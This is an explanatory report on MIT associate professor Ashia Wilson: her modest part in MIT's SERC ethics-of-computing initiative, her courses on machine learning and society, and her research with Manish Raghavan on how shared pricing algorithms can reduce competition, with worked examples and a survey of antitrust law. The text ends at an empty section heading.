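# Ashia Wilson, MIT SERC and the teaching of responsible computing

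## What SERC is and what Wilson has done in it

Ashia Wilson is an associate professor in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She studies machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. Her work covers optimization (the search for the settings that make a model perform best), algorithmic decision making, dynamical systems and fairness. According to MIT EECS's *Ashia Wilson named Junior Bose Award winner*, she earned a degree in applied mathematics with a minor in philosophy at Harvard and a doctorate in statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, and was then a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research. She joined the MIT faculty in January 2021 and became an associate professor without tenure on July 1, 2026, according to MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces 2026 Promotions*.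 She has recently worked on "data unlearning" (removing some users' data from a model that has already learned from it) and on formal ways to measure and increase fairness when an algorithm allocates something concrete, such as specialized medical treatment.

The Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC) is an initiative of the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing that produces teaching materials, funds research and holds public events. Wilson's documented role in it is small. She shares a SERC research grant with her MIT colleague Manish Raghavan and has been on the program of two SERC symposia, but she is not one of the people who run the initiative.

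Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions that people make with a model treat individuals and groups justly, and of ways to measure and improve this. Fairness is hard to measure because definitions of it can conflict. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide who gets a treatment, and that 40 of the 100 patients in one group need it, compared with 20 of the 100 in another. If the model selects exactly the patients in need, 40% of the first group and 20% of the second will get the treatment. This fully meets the standard of equal treatment for equal need, but not the standard of equal treatment rates across groups.

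Accountability means that someone must explain a system's decisions, answer for them and repair the harm they cause. A bank is accountable for its lending model if it must tell rejected applicants the reason and reopen a case when that reason turns out to be a data error.

Homogenization occurs when many decision makers use the same or similar models, so that their decisions and errors coincide. If ten employers each wrongly turn away a good applicant one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all ten will turn away the same good applicant about once in ten billion cases. If all ten use one screening model with that same error rate, it happens one time in ten. Real employers are never fully independent, so this example exaggerates the difference, but they are still more likely to all reject the same good applicant if they share a model. Firms don't have to share a model for their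 predictions to be correlated. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025), which Wilson and Raghavan co-wrote, points out that similar training data, similar benchmarks (the standard tests that developers aim at) or similar pre-trained models are enough.

### How MIT set up SERC

SERC grew out of the planning for the college. In 2019 a working group under Julie Shah, a roboticist, and Melissa Nobles, a political scientist, considered what the new college should do about the social effects of computing. In *Working Group on Social Implications and Responsibilities of Computing Final Report*, Shah and Nobles (2019) set out the aim of giving students "habits of mind and action", a phrase that SERC still uses. They thought it far better to teach ethics inside technical courses than in one stand-alone class. They also wanted research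 on the subject. Faculty and students at MIT had told the group that some peers and supervisors saw policy or ethics as a distraction from the real work, and Shah and Nobles suggested looking at whether tenure-track incentives put people off.

The report's most useful pages are probably those on how the plan could fail. MIT might hand ethics to a unit outside the college, as a service, or come to regard it as lower-prestige work. It might create a new discipline that studied the ethics of computing in isolation from the rest of teaching and research, or it might change very little.

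SERC's structure makes sense given that background, though Shah and Nobles offered several possible structures and did not prescribe this one. It is a cross-cutting initiative led by professors who hold chairs elsewhere in MIT. In a 2021 *3 Questions* interview with MIT News, Shah said that even SERC's postdoctoral researchers would be based in a home department, school or the college, with part of their time set aside for SERC. This arrangement depends on faculty whose main job is something else, such as Wilson.

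Two associate deans of the college normally lead SERC together. MIT appointed the first pair, Shah and the physicist and historian of science David Kaiser, in September 2019. *A responsible path to computing advances* (Zimmerman, 2020) reports that by the following spring they were planning courses with teachers from several fields, short case studies, and regular meetings between computing researchers and scholars from elsewhere in the university. The philosopher Caspar Hare and Georgia Perakis, a professor of management and operations research, took over on September 1, 2022, according to MIT News' *Caspar Hare, Georgia Perakis named associate deans of Social and Ethical Responsibilities*. By July 2024 Nikos Trichakis, also a professor of management, was interim associate dean, and he later took the post permanently. Hare stepped down on September 1, 2025, and Brian Hedden, a philosopher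 whose work includes algorithmic fairness, succeeded him on January 16, 2026. Each of the three appointed pairs has had one member from the humanities and one from engineering or management, although Kaiser is also a physicist.

MIT News' *Brian Hedden named co-associate dean of Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing* gives 2020 as the year SERC began, but the 2022 announcement treats Shah and Kaiser's term as the initiative's first three years, which would make it 2019. Presumably, the leaders were appointed in 2019 and the programs started in 2020.

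SERC's teaching materials include case studies, classroom projects and homework assignments, many of them free to use through MIT OpenCourseWare's *Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC)* (2026). In its Scholars Program, undergraduate and graduate students work on ethical questions in computing alongside postdoctoral mentors. SERC also runs an annual prize competition for students. Its public events are mainly symposia with faculty talks, panels and student posters. SERC added research grants in 2024, which brought Wilson's work under its name.

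### The seed grants

A seed grant is a modest sum meant to get a project far enough along to attract larger support. SERC's first call for seed grant proposals drew nearly 70. On July 17, 2024, Park (2024) announced in *Inaugural SERC seed grants aim to advance ethical and responsible computing practices* that 16 projects, with leads from nine departments, would receive up to $100,000 each. Raghavan and Wilson led one of them, "Information Sharing, Competition, and Collusion via Algorithms". Collusion is coordination between firms that ought to be competing, usually to keep prices up. The announcement doesn't give the size of their award. Other projects included work on the allocation of donated kidneys, the labeling of AI-generated posts, and the use of generative AI in conversations between doctors and patients.

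The pricing paper by Jo and colleagues appeared in March 2025, eight months after the award. Both grant holders are among its four authors, and it deals with competition between firms that use similar algorithms. These facts suggest that the paper came from the project, but they do not establish that SERC funded it.

Later rounds were smaller and more competitive. In June 2025, SERC chose eight projects from over 65 proposals and offered up to $75,000 each (Diehl, 2025, *Second round of SERC seed grants awarded to MIT scholars*). In August 2026, it chose eight from over 70 and offered up to $92,000 each (Diehl, 2026, *SERC awards third round of seed grants to MIT researchers*). Roughly 23% of proposals succeeded in the first round, about 12% in the second and about 11% in the third. The maximum total funding fell from $1.6 million to $600,000, then rose to $736,000. The subjects also changed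 a little, with 2026 projects on the environmental effects of data centers, the communities that bear the burdens of AI infrastructure and why groups of AI agents fail. None of these had a close counterpart in 2024.

Wilson is not among the project leads in either later round, but this means little because no lead from one round appears in another. SERC may have a rule against repeat awards or may simply prefer new people.

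### Wilson's record by date

Wilson's first known appearance at SERC came before the grant. SERC held its inaugural symposium on April 18, 2023, and the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's agenda lists Wilson as one of four speakers in a session chaired by the college's dean, Daniel Huttenlocher. The others were Vivek Farias (operations management), Sendhil Mullainathan (computation and behavioral science) and Ashesh Rambachan (economics). Raghavan spoke in a different session that day. The agenda links to a video beside Wilson's name, so the talk very probably took place, but no title is listed. Park (2023), in *Bringing the social and ethical responsibilities of computing to the forefront*, names "algorithms and humans" as one of the day's three session themes and describes several of the research talks without naming the speakers, so it is unclear which, if any, was Wilson's.

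The seed grant followed in July 2024. A talk on the project was part of a symposium on May 1, 2025, which had 15 talks on research from the first round of grants. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *MIT Ethics of Computing Research Symposium 2025* lists Raghavan and Wilson as the speakers for their project. MIT's events calendar lists their talk from 11:45 to 12:10, under the heading "AI Governance & Digital Ethics".

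The talk was less of a distinction than it might look on a CV, because nearly every funded project got one. Of the 16 projects in the first round, 15 were on the program; the missing one was a study of the "dark side" of using generative AI. A committee with members from all five of MIT's schools and the college had chosen the projects a year earlier. Hare, who was still associate dean at the time of the symposium, called the result "a collective community judgment" about the most exciting work of this kind at MIT. Hare was the host, so that description may be a little generous, but fewer than one in four proposals were selected.

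The program leaves a little doubt about who spoke. It also paired the political scientist Adam Berinsky with David Rand, but MIT's *Bringing meaning into technology deployment* (2025) reports that Berinsky presented with a doctoral student, Gabrielle Péloquin-Skulski. The listing is therefore good evidence that Wilson and Raghavan's project was presented, but weaker evidence that both of them spoke. MIT's account doesn't settle this because it covers only one talk from each of the day's four themes, and the talk it covers from their theme is Berinsky's.

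The available record of Wilson's involvement with SERC ends in May 2025. Holders of second-round grants gave the faculty talks at the next year's symposium, on April 30, 2026, and the program, MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *MIT Ethics of Computing Research Symposium*, does not mention Wilson. Some first-round grant holders returned in other roles. For example, Justin Reich, who had a 2024 grant for research on teachers and generative AI, moderated a panel on education.

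MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Leadership and Administration* lists Hedden and Trichakis as SERC's associate deans and Cory Harris as its program manager. It does not list Wilson. The promotion notice from MIT EECS covers her courses, teaching awards and research prizes but mentions no SERC role. None of these documents credits her with sitting on a SERC committee, supervising SERC Scholars or writing a SERC case study.

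The public record of Wilson's work in SERC consists of one grant and two symposium appearances. She is not currently an associate dean, since a leadership list would certainly include her if she were. Case studies carry their authors' names, so one by Wilson would be easy to identify. Committee work and student mentoring are much less visible, and a professor could do a fair amount of either without a news office mentioning it. In the 2021 interview, Kaiser named nine faculty members who had made SERC materials for their own courses through its "action groups", small teams of faculty from different fields. Wilson was not one of them, but she had been on the faculty for only a few months.

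Wilson takes part in SERC as a researcher whose project it funds, not as one of the people who run it. She and Raghavan proposed the project and received a grant. The associate deans direct SERC's research, teaching and public programs as a whole, and other people are responsible for particular parts. Kaiser, for example, stayed on as editor of the case studies after he stepped down as associate dean. Many more people have contributed something; MIT News put the number of faculty members whom Shah and Kaiser had involved in their three years at about 80. Some people have both led SERC and received a grant from it. Trichakis was interim associate dean when SERC announced the first grants, and he also co-led one of the winning projects, on kidney transplants.

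Wilson has also taught Introduction to Machine Learning, which the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing includes among the classes that have worked with SERC to add social and ethical material. A team of graduate students began that work in a year when Leslie Kaelbling was teaching the course, so the course's link to SERC is not evidence that Wilson wrote any of the material.

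## What Wilson teaches and how ethics enters computing courses

Since 2022 Wilson has taught mainly in two MIT courses. Introduction to Machine Learning is a technical course to which SERC has helped add ethical questions. AI, Decision Making, and Society is about what happens when institutions use algorithms to make decisions about people. There are decent arguments for both approaches to teaching responsible computing, and also for doubting that either changes what graduates do at work.

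### Wilson's courses

MIT EECS's *Courses offered in Spring-2022* and *Courses offered in Spring-2026* both list Wilson under Introduction to Machine Learning (6.3900 or 6.390, formerly 6.036), and a copy of her website adds spring 2023. She probably taught a recitation section, which is a smaller group, rather than lecturing to the whole class. Both MIT lists give eight names without separating lecturers from recitation instructors, but the names after the first one or two are in alphabetical order, which suggests that the lecturers come first. Wilson is last on both lists.

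She has had a much larger part in AI, Decision Making, and Society (6.3950, or 6.3952 for graduate students), which she taught every fall from 2022 to 2025, each time with one colleague. MIT EECS's *Courses offered in Fall-2022* and *Courses offered in Fall-2023* list her with Manish Raghavan, who shares her SERC grant. *Courses offered in Fall-2024* lists her with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had taught a course on AI values and misuse the year before, and *Courses offered in Fall-2025* lists her with Marzyeh Ghassemi, who works on machine learning for health care. The course catalog, MIT's *Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (Course 6)*, also names Asuman Ozdaglar and Aleksander Madry as instructors, but none of those four lists shows either of them teaching the course. It is unclear whether Wilson taught it in fall 2026, because MIT EECS's *Courses offered in Fall-2026*, as it stood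 in May, gave no lecturer for it or for dozens of other courses.

In spring 2025 Wilson also taught a graduate seminar by herself, Topics in Data Science for Society (6.S964). According to MIT EECS's *Special Subjects Spring 2025*, it dealt with four goals:

- robustness, which includes measuring how uncertain a model's predictions are and whether they hold up on new data
- sustainability, which includes AI systems that use less energy
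- data protection, which includes the "unlearning" that Wilson studies
- plurality, which includes the effect of AI on inequality

The seminar treated social goals as research problems, and students needed a background in machine learning and statistics. It met for two hours a week, with ten more hours of work expected outside class. Students took short reading quizzes, presented a paper and wrote one of their own. The seminar is not on the spring 2026 list.

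### Feedback loops in AI, Decision Making, and Society

The fall course requires much less preparation. It has no prerequisites, though students must at least be taking a course in probability, statistics or discrete mathematics alongside it. Someone could therefore take it before any course in machine learning. It covers several ways of drawing conclusions from data. Causal inference is the attempt to tell whether one thing caused another or merely accompanied it. Hypothesis testing checks whether a pattern could easily be due to chance. In supervised learning, a model learns from past cases whose outcomes are known. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow.

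Students then look at how people apply these methods in criminal justice, health care, finance and social media. Many of the decisions involved can seriously affect someone's health, freedom, income or opportunities. MIT's catalog emphasizes "non-obvious interactions, undesirable feedback loops, and unintended consequences".

A feedback loop arises when a system's decisions shape the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. For example, suppose two police districts each have 100 incidents a year, but past records show 60 in the first and 40 in the second, perhaps because police used to patrol the first more heavily. Suppose also that police record an incident only when a patrol sees it, so a district with 60% of the patrols records 60 of its 100 incidents. If the police now divide their patrols 60/40 to match the records, they will record 60 and 40 incidents again.

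A supervised model that had learned from the old records to predict a 60/40 split would look perfectly accurate on the new ones. Hypothesis testing would become more misleading as the records accumulated. If each recorded incident were equally likely to come from either district, a gap at least as large as 60 to 40 would still turn up about 6% of the time, so a careful analyst might have doubts. After five more years the records would stand at 360 and 240, and the chance of a gap that large under the same assumption would be about one in a million. With six times as much data, the police would be almost certain that the first district had more crime. They would be wrong, because the gap in the records came from the patrols.

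The records become more skewed if the police send every patrol to the district with more recorded crime. They record all 100 incidents there and none in the second district, so the totals become 160 and 40. The first district now has 80% of the recorded incidents but still only half of the real ones. After another year, the totals are 260 and 40, and the first district's share is 87%.

Causal inference helps here because it focuses on how many incidents the police would have recorded if they had patrolled both districts equally. With the 60/40 split, anyone who kept track of the patrols could have worked this out by dividing each district's new records by its share of the patrols, which gives 60/0.6 = 100 and 40/0.4 = 100. But this correction fails when every patrol goes to one district, because zero incidents divided by zero patrols gives no estimate. Someone has to go to the second district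 to learn anything about it. In reinforcement learning, trying an option that looks worse in order to learn more is called exploration. In this example, exploration wouldn't reduce the number of incidents recorded, since a tenth of the patrols would record 10 incidents in either district.

Old data can also affect predictions after a policy changes. If the police switched from the original 60/40 split to equal patrols, they would record 50 crimes in each district the next year, but the totals would be 110 and 90. A model trained on all the records would keep predicting more crime in the first district for years.

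Real police forces also hear about crimes from residents, so the loop should be weaker in practice, although residents' willingness to call the police varies by place too.

### SERC's questions and case studies

Introduction to Machine Learning is an example of embedded ethics teaching, which puts ethical questions inside technical courses instead of in a separate one. Students work in pairs in a weekly lab, then discuss their work with an instructor, who checks it off. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, each lab comes with a SERC question and a discussion prompt meant to connect the technical content to "the social consequences of seemingly-technical design decisions". A lab on classification, for instance, could lead to a discussion of which mistakes matter most, and to whom. Leslie Kaelbling, Serena Booth, Marion Boulicault, Dheekshita Kumar, Rodrigo Ochigame and Tess Smidt wrote the material,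 and Wilson is not among its authors.

The course's catalog entry lists only technical topics. Students who sign up for gradient-based methods and neural networks also study the ethical questions, whether or not they would have chosen to.

SERC's materials for other courses differ slightly. For a course on natural language processing, Jacob Andreas, Catherine D'Ignazio and Harini Suresh wrote an assignment in which students assess who created a dataset and how, what its limitations might be, and what people should and should not use it for. For a software course, Rob Miller and Abby Jaques wrote a class activity about a proposed change to how a social media site ranks posts. Students consider who would benefit, who might suffer, and how the site could reduce the harms and spread them fairly.

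SERC also commissions short, peer-reviewed case studies that teachers in many fields can use. One of these, "Understanding Potential Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle" by Suresh and John Guttag, came out in summer 2021. The patrol example shows why it helps to examine the whole life cycle, from gathering data to acting on a model's output. The model reproduces its data accurately, but the trouble comes from how the police collected the data and used the predictions.

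Sarah Cen and Raghavan wrote the winter 2023 case "The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule". A rule can be right on average and still be wrong about a particular person. Suppose 90 of 100 loan applicants with a certain profile would default. A bank that rejects all 100 turns away ten people who would have repaid. More data might identify some of those ten but probably not all of them, which leaves the question of what the bank owes the rest. The case's keywords include rights and duties, individualization, uncertainty and harm.

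Raghavan and Ghassemi, two of the three people who have taught AI, Decision Making, and Society with Wilson, are SERC case authors. Ghassemi co-wrote a case on fairness in chest X-ray diagnosis. SERC also has a case on pretrial risk assessment, which would suit the criminal justice part of the course. This would make it easy for Wilson to use SERC cases in her teaching, but it doesn't show that she assigned any.

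### Embedded teaching or a dedicated course

Harvard tried a dedicated ethics course before it added ethics to its other computing courses. Harvard Magazine's *Confronting pitfalls of machine learning, artificial intelligence* describes how the computer scientist Barbara Grosz introduced a course on intelligent systems and their ethical challenges in fall 2015. By the following year, more than 140 students had applied for its 25 places. This interest encouraged Grosz to ask colleagues to include some ethics in their own courses. Most did not know enough ethics to be comfortable teaching it, so she and the philosopher Alison Simmons arranged for philosophy graduate students and postdoctoral fellows to teach the modules. The program, Embedded EthiCS, began in four courses in spring 2017, reached eight a year later and soon grew to 18.

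The best argument for embedding ethics in technical courses is probably that it reaches every student who takes them, while a dedicated ethics course is likely to draw students who already care. An embedded module also raises ethical questions while students are learning to make the relevant design decisions. If many courses include such modules, students get repeated practice and may come to see ethical questions as an ordinary part of engineering. Shah and Nobles also preferred embedding for MIT.

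One question in a busy weekly lab can't be discussed in much depth, and because it is part of a check-off, students may treat it as one more thing to get past. The quality of the discussion also depends on the instructor, and a large course has many. Harvard addresses this last problem by using philosophers, but it has to find and pay them.

A dedicated course has time for problems that don't fit within one week's technical topic. To understand the patrol example properly, a student needs some supervised learning, a hypothesis test, a causal correction and the idea of exploration. Introduction to Machine Learning covers some of this in separate parts of the course, but its catalog description doesn't include hypothesis testing or causal inference. AI, Decision Making, and Society has four hours of class and eight hours of other work a week for a full term.

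A separate ethics course also allows time for longer moral arguments, which would be hard to cover well during a lab check-off. MIT has such a course, Ethics of Computing, which the philosopher Brad Skow and the computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama developed and taught together. MIT's *Bridging philosophy and AI to explore computing ethics* describes one of their students, Titus Roesler, writing a final paper on who is morally responsible when an autonomous vehicle hits and kills a pedestrian.

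Wilson's course falls between the two models. It is a separate course, but EECS faculty teach it and much of its content is statistics and machine learning. It therefore avoids the worst problem people see in stand-alone ethics classes, that students learn to discuss ethics separately from building systems. Like any separate course, though, it reaches only the students who enroll.

MIT uses both approaches. Its EECS course list for spring 2026 has Introduction to Machine Learning alongside Ghassemi's Ethical Machine Learning in Human Deployments and a course on the moral, political and computational foundations of AI alignment. The two approaches make up for each other's weaknesses fairly well, since a short question in a required lab may lead a student to take the longer course.

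### Whether the teaching changes conduct

The evidence from Harvard is encouraging but weak. In surveys, 80% to 90% of students in classes with ethics modules approved of the teaching and wanted more of it. This is more impressive than it would be for an ethics elective, because most of these students had presumably enrolled to learn computing. But the surveys date from the program's first years, and Harvard Magazine reports the result without a sample size or a comparison group. Above all, the surveys measured whether students liked the teaching, which doesn't show that they learned much from it or changed their behavior.

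The courses may also have little effect on conduct, even if students learn a lot. An engineer may see a problem and have no authority to fix it, or may face a deadline and a manager who doesn't want to hear about it. Responsibility is often spread over many people. In March 2018 a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, with a human operator behind the wheel. The magazine says responsibility might lie with the operator, the company testing the car, the designers of the AI system or the makers of its sensors. One well-taught engineer at one of those companies might not have prevented the death. On this view, laws and company procedures matter far more than coursework.

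That is persuasive for harms that someone foresaw and accepted, but much less so for harms like the one in the patrol example, where a well-meaning engineer would get the wrong answer and the usual accuracy check would confirm it. Knowing that the records depend on the patrols would help that engineer. Both kinds of harm happen, so how much the teaching can achieve depends on how often people fail to notice a problem and how often they notice it and go ahead. Amazon began developing a recruiting tool in 2014 that soon discriminated against women. Abandoning it in 2017 required people who could spot the bias and people with the power to drop the project.

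A better evaluation would test whether students notice problems that nobody has pointed out. A university could include the ethical questions in randomly chosen sections of a large course and leave them out of the others. It could then give every student the same technical task with a hidden flaw, such as records that depend on where the police patrolled, and count how many caught it. Introduction to Machine Learning would suit this well because it has weekly labs and many instructors. To find out about conduct, the researchers would have to ask the same people, a few years into their jobs, whether they had ever objected to a system they were building and what happened when they did.

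## Wilson's research with Manish Raghavan on shared pricing algorithms

Wilson and Raghavan wrote their pricing paper with Nathanael Jo of MIT and Kathleen Creel of Northeastern University. It examines personalized pricing, in which firms charge some people more than others for the same thing, and what happens when rival firms' algorithms make the same mistakes. The researchers conclude that these shared mistakes leave buyers worse off, and that a firm may even prefer a less accurate algorithm if its rival uses it too.

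The March 2025 preprint lists no funder. Jo, Wilson and colleagues presented an earlier version, *When Does Homogenization Reduce Competition in Algorithmic Personalized Pricing?*, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, so the research was under way by the year of the SERC grant and may have started before it.

### An example with two firms

An invented example, not from the paper, shows the effect. Two firms sell the same product, and each has an algorithm that predicts with 80% accuracy whether a buyer would pay $30. Each firm quotes the buyer $30 if its algorithm predicts yes and $10 otherwise.

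Sharing an algorithm affects buyers even when the predictions are equally accurate. If the algorithms' errors are independent, a buyer who would pay $30 gets the high price from both firms 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and at least one low offer the other 36%. If the firms share one algorithm, they make every mistake together, so the second firm gives the buyer no extra chance at a low offer, and the buyer gets one only 20% of the time. A buyer who can afford only $10 goes without when both firms wrongly quote $30, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% of the time with a shared algorithm.

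Now suppose there are 100 buyers, 75 of whom would pay $30, and the product costs nothing to make. Suppose also that when one firm quotes $30 and the other $10, one in ten of those 75 buyers takes the high price anyway, perhaps because they didn't compare. On average:

| | Independent errors | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid by buyers willing to pay $30 | $23.44 | $26.00 |
| Purchases by the 25 low-budget buyers | 24 | 20 |
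| Profit for each firm | $999 | $1,075 |

This calculation assumes that the pricing rule stays the same and that each firm keeps following its algorithm after the switch to a shared one. With these numbers, neither firm could gain by ignoring its algorithm, but real firms could change the two prices.

### How correlation affects buyers and firms

The paper's theory has the same structure but uses variables instead of numbers. The correlation between the two algorithms' errors, ρ, runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (as correlated as possible). If both algorithms have accuracy a, they both correctly identify a buyer who would pay the high price with probability a² + ρ(a − a²). At 80% accuracy, this is 64% when ρ is 0, 72% when ρ is 0.5 and 80% when ρ is 1. Only shared errors count as correlation here, since two good algorithms will often agree just by being right.

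The main theorem is that consumer welfare falls as ρ rises. It holds accuracy and the pricing rule fixed, and it covers only cases where following the algorithm is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing its own pricing alone. The proof compares buyers who get two different offers with buyers who get two identical ones, which become more common as correlation rises. With different offers, a low-budget buyer can always buy, and a buyer who would pay more gets the low price at least half the time. With identical offers, the low-budget buyer sometimes goes without, and the other buyer gets the low price at most half the time.

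A firm that quotes the high price wants its rival to do the same, but a firm that quotes the low price would rather be the only one. Firms gain overall from correlation if buyers are sensitive enough to price. Let θ be the share of buyers who would pay the high price, R the ratio of the high profit per sale to the low one, and σ the chance that such a buyer takes the high offer when a low one is available. Firms then prefer correlation when σ is below (Rθ − 1) / (2θ(R − 1)). In the example, this threshold is about 0.42 and σ is 0.1, so firms prefer correlation.

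Firms may also give up a good deal of accuracy to share an algorithm. With the same θ, R and σ as in the example, Jo and colleagues report that firms would rather share an algorithm that is right 60% of the time than have independent ones that are right 72% of the time. Calculated from the paper's payoffs, the break-even point is slightly lower, at about 71%. In some cases firms would follow a shared algorithm that is no better than a coin flip, because each would then know what the other was about to charge.

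### Experiments on census data

Jo and colleagues tested this with US Census data from 2018, treating an income above $50,000 as willingness to pay the high price. Two simulated firms each trained an algorithm on data from 68,482 Californians, then made predictions about the same 58,700 other people. Each firm could use a random forest, which combines many decision trees, or logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted characteristics. The forests were more accurate, but the regressions' errors were more correlated. Over 15 random splits of the training data, the firms earned more on average with regression when buyers were price-sensitive and the high price was much more profitable than the low one.

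The researchers picked settings that would create this trade-off, including just nine trees per forest. More trees would normally make the forests more accurate and more alike, so the experiment shows that the trade-off can arise but gives little evidence of how often firms face it.

In a second experiment, one firm had data from Texas and the other from Florida. Both could replace some or all of it with Californian data in which the researchers had corrupted 25% of the labels. When the high price was six times as profitable as the low one and σ was 0.1, the only equilibrium had one firm taking 90% of its data from this flawed common source and the other taking 70%. When the high price was ten times as profitable, both firms used only the common source. A tenfold difference in profits can come from a much smaller difference in prices. If a ride costs $10 to provide, for example, fares of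 $20 and $11 yield profits of $10 and $1.

The theory also assumes that the firms know each other's accuracy and can't change the two prices. Brand loyalty weakens the result, because a firm with loyal customers gains from matching its rival's prices, while the rival would rather undercut it. With four or five firms, shared algorithms are stable mainly when they are very accurate and the high price is at least five times as profitable as the low one.

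The paper also contains no evidence from real purchases. The Federal Trade Commission may provide some. It is asking Delta, Uber, Target and about six other companies how they use personal data to set individual prices, according to Law360's *FTC Probes Delta, Uber, Others Over Data-Driven Pricing*.

### Price fixing, tacit collusion and correlated predictions

In price fixing, firms agree on what to charge. If the two firms in the example agreed never to offer the $10 price, each would earn $1,125, and all 25 low-budget buyers would go without. But either firm could then earn $1,235 by secretly offering discounts to the buyers its algorithm marked as low-budget, so the agreement would need some way to deter cheating.

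Tacit collusion can produce the same prices without an agreement. Each firm keeps its price high because it expects the other to retaliate if it doesn't. Cheating would gain a firm $110 once, but the firm would lose $126 in every later round if its rival responded by going back to independent discounting. A reasonably patient firm would therefore keep its price high.

Firms with correlated predictions don't need promises or threats to keep them following the shared algorithm. Each firm earns $1,075 by following it and has no reason to deviate, even if the firms compete only once. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Jo and colleagues nevertheless call correlation "a new mechanism for achieving collusion". That label seems too broad for two firms that each buy the best algorithm available, and Jo and colleagues accept in the preprint that such firms are probably not breaking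 the law. The label fits much better when a firm chooses a worse algorithm because its rival has it.

### The case for better pricing algorithms

The theorem compares algorithms of equal accuracy, but a shared service may have far more information than any single firm. This matters for hotels and other businesses with limited capacity. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026) find in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* that sharing occupancy data intensifies competition, because firms compete over current conditions instead of average ones. They also find that fuller firms have less to gain from collusion, since they have little room for each other's customers.

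In *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, Rhodes and Zhou (2024) find that personalized prices benefit consumers and hurt firms when most potential buyers are already in the market, and have the opposite effect when many are not. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) argues that algorithms mostly amplify existing market conditions, so they increase competition among many varied sellers but may help a few similar ones coordinate.

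These are good reasons not to condemn pricing algorithms in general, but weaker reasons to defend sharing one. In the example, a shared algorithm would have to be right 96% of the time to serve low-budget buyers as well as two independent ones that are each right 80% of the time. Buyers willing to pay $30 would then get a discount only 4% of the time.

Firms can also share information without letting one company design everyone's pricing algorithm. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal (2026) find that information sharing raises total welfare when sellers design their own algorithms and lowers it when a third party designs a common one. Sharing also harms consumers more under the common design. The efficiency argument is therefore a stronger case for better data than for a common source of prices.

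### An algorithm that hides strong demand

Even perfect information can hurt buyers if the algorithm controls who gets it. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) study firms that compete repeatedly and rely on an algorithm to learn how strong demand is. The firms are most tempted to undercut each other when demand is strong, because there is more profit to take. The algorithm that maximizes their joint profit discloses the exact level of demand when it is weak, but hides how strong it is when it is strong.

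For example, suppose two firms with no costs can sell s − p units at a price of p, where s is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 120. A monopolist would charge half of s. If the firms knew that s was 120, they might have to charge about 27 or less, instead of 60, to remove the temptation to undercut each other. Suppose the algorithm discloses s only when it is below 80, which is the best cutoff for firms with a certain degree of patience. When s is 70, the firms charge 35. When s is above 80, they know only that it averages 100, so they charge 50. Buyers pay 50 even when s is 90 and a monopolist would charge 45.

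Earlier research was more reassuring because it assumed that algorithms disclose everything, which sets off price cuts when demand is strong. With selective disclosure, prices are at least as high as under full disclosure at every level of demand. In Wilson and Raghavan's paper, the harm comes from shared errors about individual buyers and needs no retaliation. Here, the algorithm knows market demand perfectly, and the threat of a price war deters firms from undercutting each other.

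The result depends on the details of the market. In a March revision, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that a more accurate algorithm can help buyers if costs, rather than demand, are uncertain. They also find that full disclosure is best for the firms in a standard case with differentiated products. In their January version, the algorithm hid a middle range of demand in that case.

Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the theory to RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords and has over 80% of the market for algorithmic pricing of apartment buildings. RealPage keeps its detailed data from its clients and makes its recommendations harder to reject than to accept. This fits the theory, but they have no direct evidence that the company withholds data to prevent price cuts. The company's stated reason for withholding it seems to be antitrust risk.

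### What US competition law now allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, requires an agreement. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, says that the most-litigated form of algorithmic collusion is a shared algorithm that acts as a cartel manager, collecting competitors' information and setting pricing rules. The hard question is whether firms that use such an algorithm have agreed to anything.

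The leading recent decision is *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about hotel pricing software that the federal appeals court for the western states decided in August 2025. According to *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026), the court held that competitors who subscribe to the same price-recommendation service engage only in parallel conduct, which does not establish an agreement. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2026, which leaves it in force in those states without endorsing it.

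Shared pricing tools still carry legal risk, especially when they pool competitors' private data. The Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage bars it from basing recommendations on competitors' data from the previous 12 months. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the department also reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, and a federal court let a group of state attorneys general pursue claims against RealPage and three landlords.

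Sethi thinks the Sherman Act should reach much further. Courts tolerate tacit collusion between people partly because they can't easily tell it from an honest response to the market, and partly because they could stop it only by regulating prices or restricting public price information. An algorithm is easier to examine and replace. For a shared service, Sethi proposes testing whether subscribers' average prices rise as more firms join. The test is promising, but a court would have to rule out the possibility that firms sign up when demand is growing.

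That test wouldn't catch firms that build similar algorithms separately. For these cases, Jo and colleagues suggest treating the choice of a less accurate algorithm as a "plus factor", a fact that helps show that parallel behavior is collusion. Courts already give weight to conduct that goes against a firm's own interests, and the first firm to switch to a worse algorithm loses money until its rival follows. Once both have switched, however, each may gain nothing by going back alone, so their current behavior looks like ordinary self-interest. A court would need records from the time of the switch, such as accuracy scores for the algorithms each firm turned down.

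## What Wilson says accountable machine learning requires

Wilson's clearest public comments on how institutions should use machine learning were to MIT News, about three papers led by Shomik Jain, a doctoral student she advises. She presents randomization as a way to allocate scarce goods more fairly, calls for more thought before companies deploy AI in high-stakes settings, and wants better methods for studying long conversations with AI models. She doesn't use the word "accountable" in these remarks, but each position relates to whether anyone can explain a system's decisions and answer for them.

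### Competing claims and weighted lotteries

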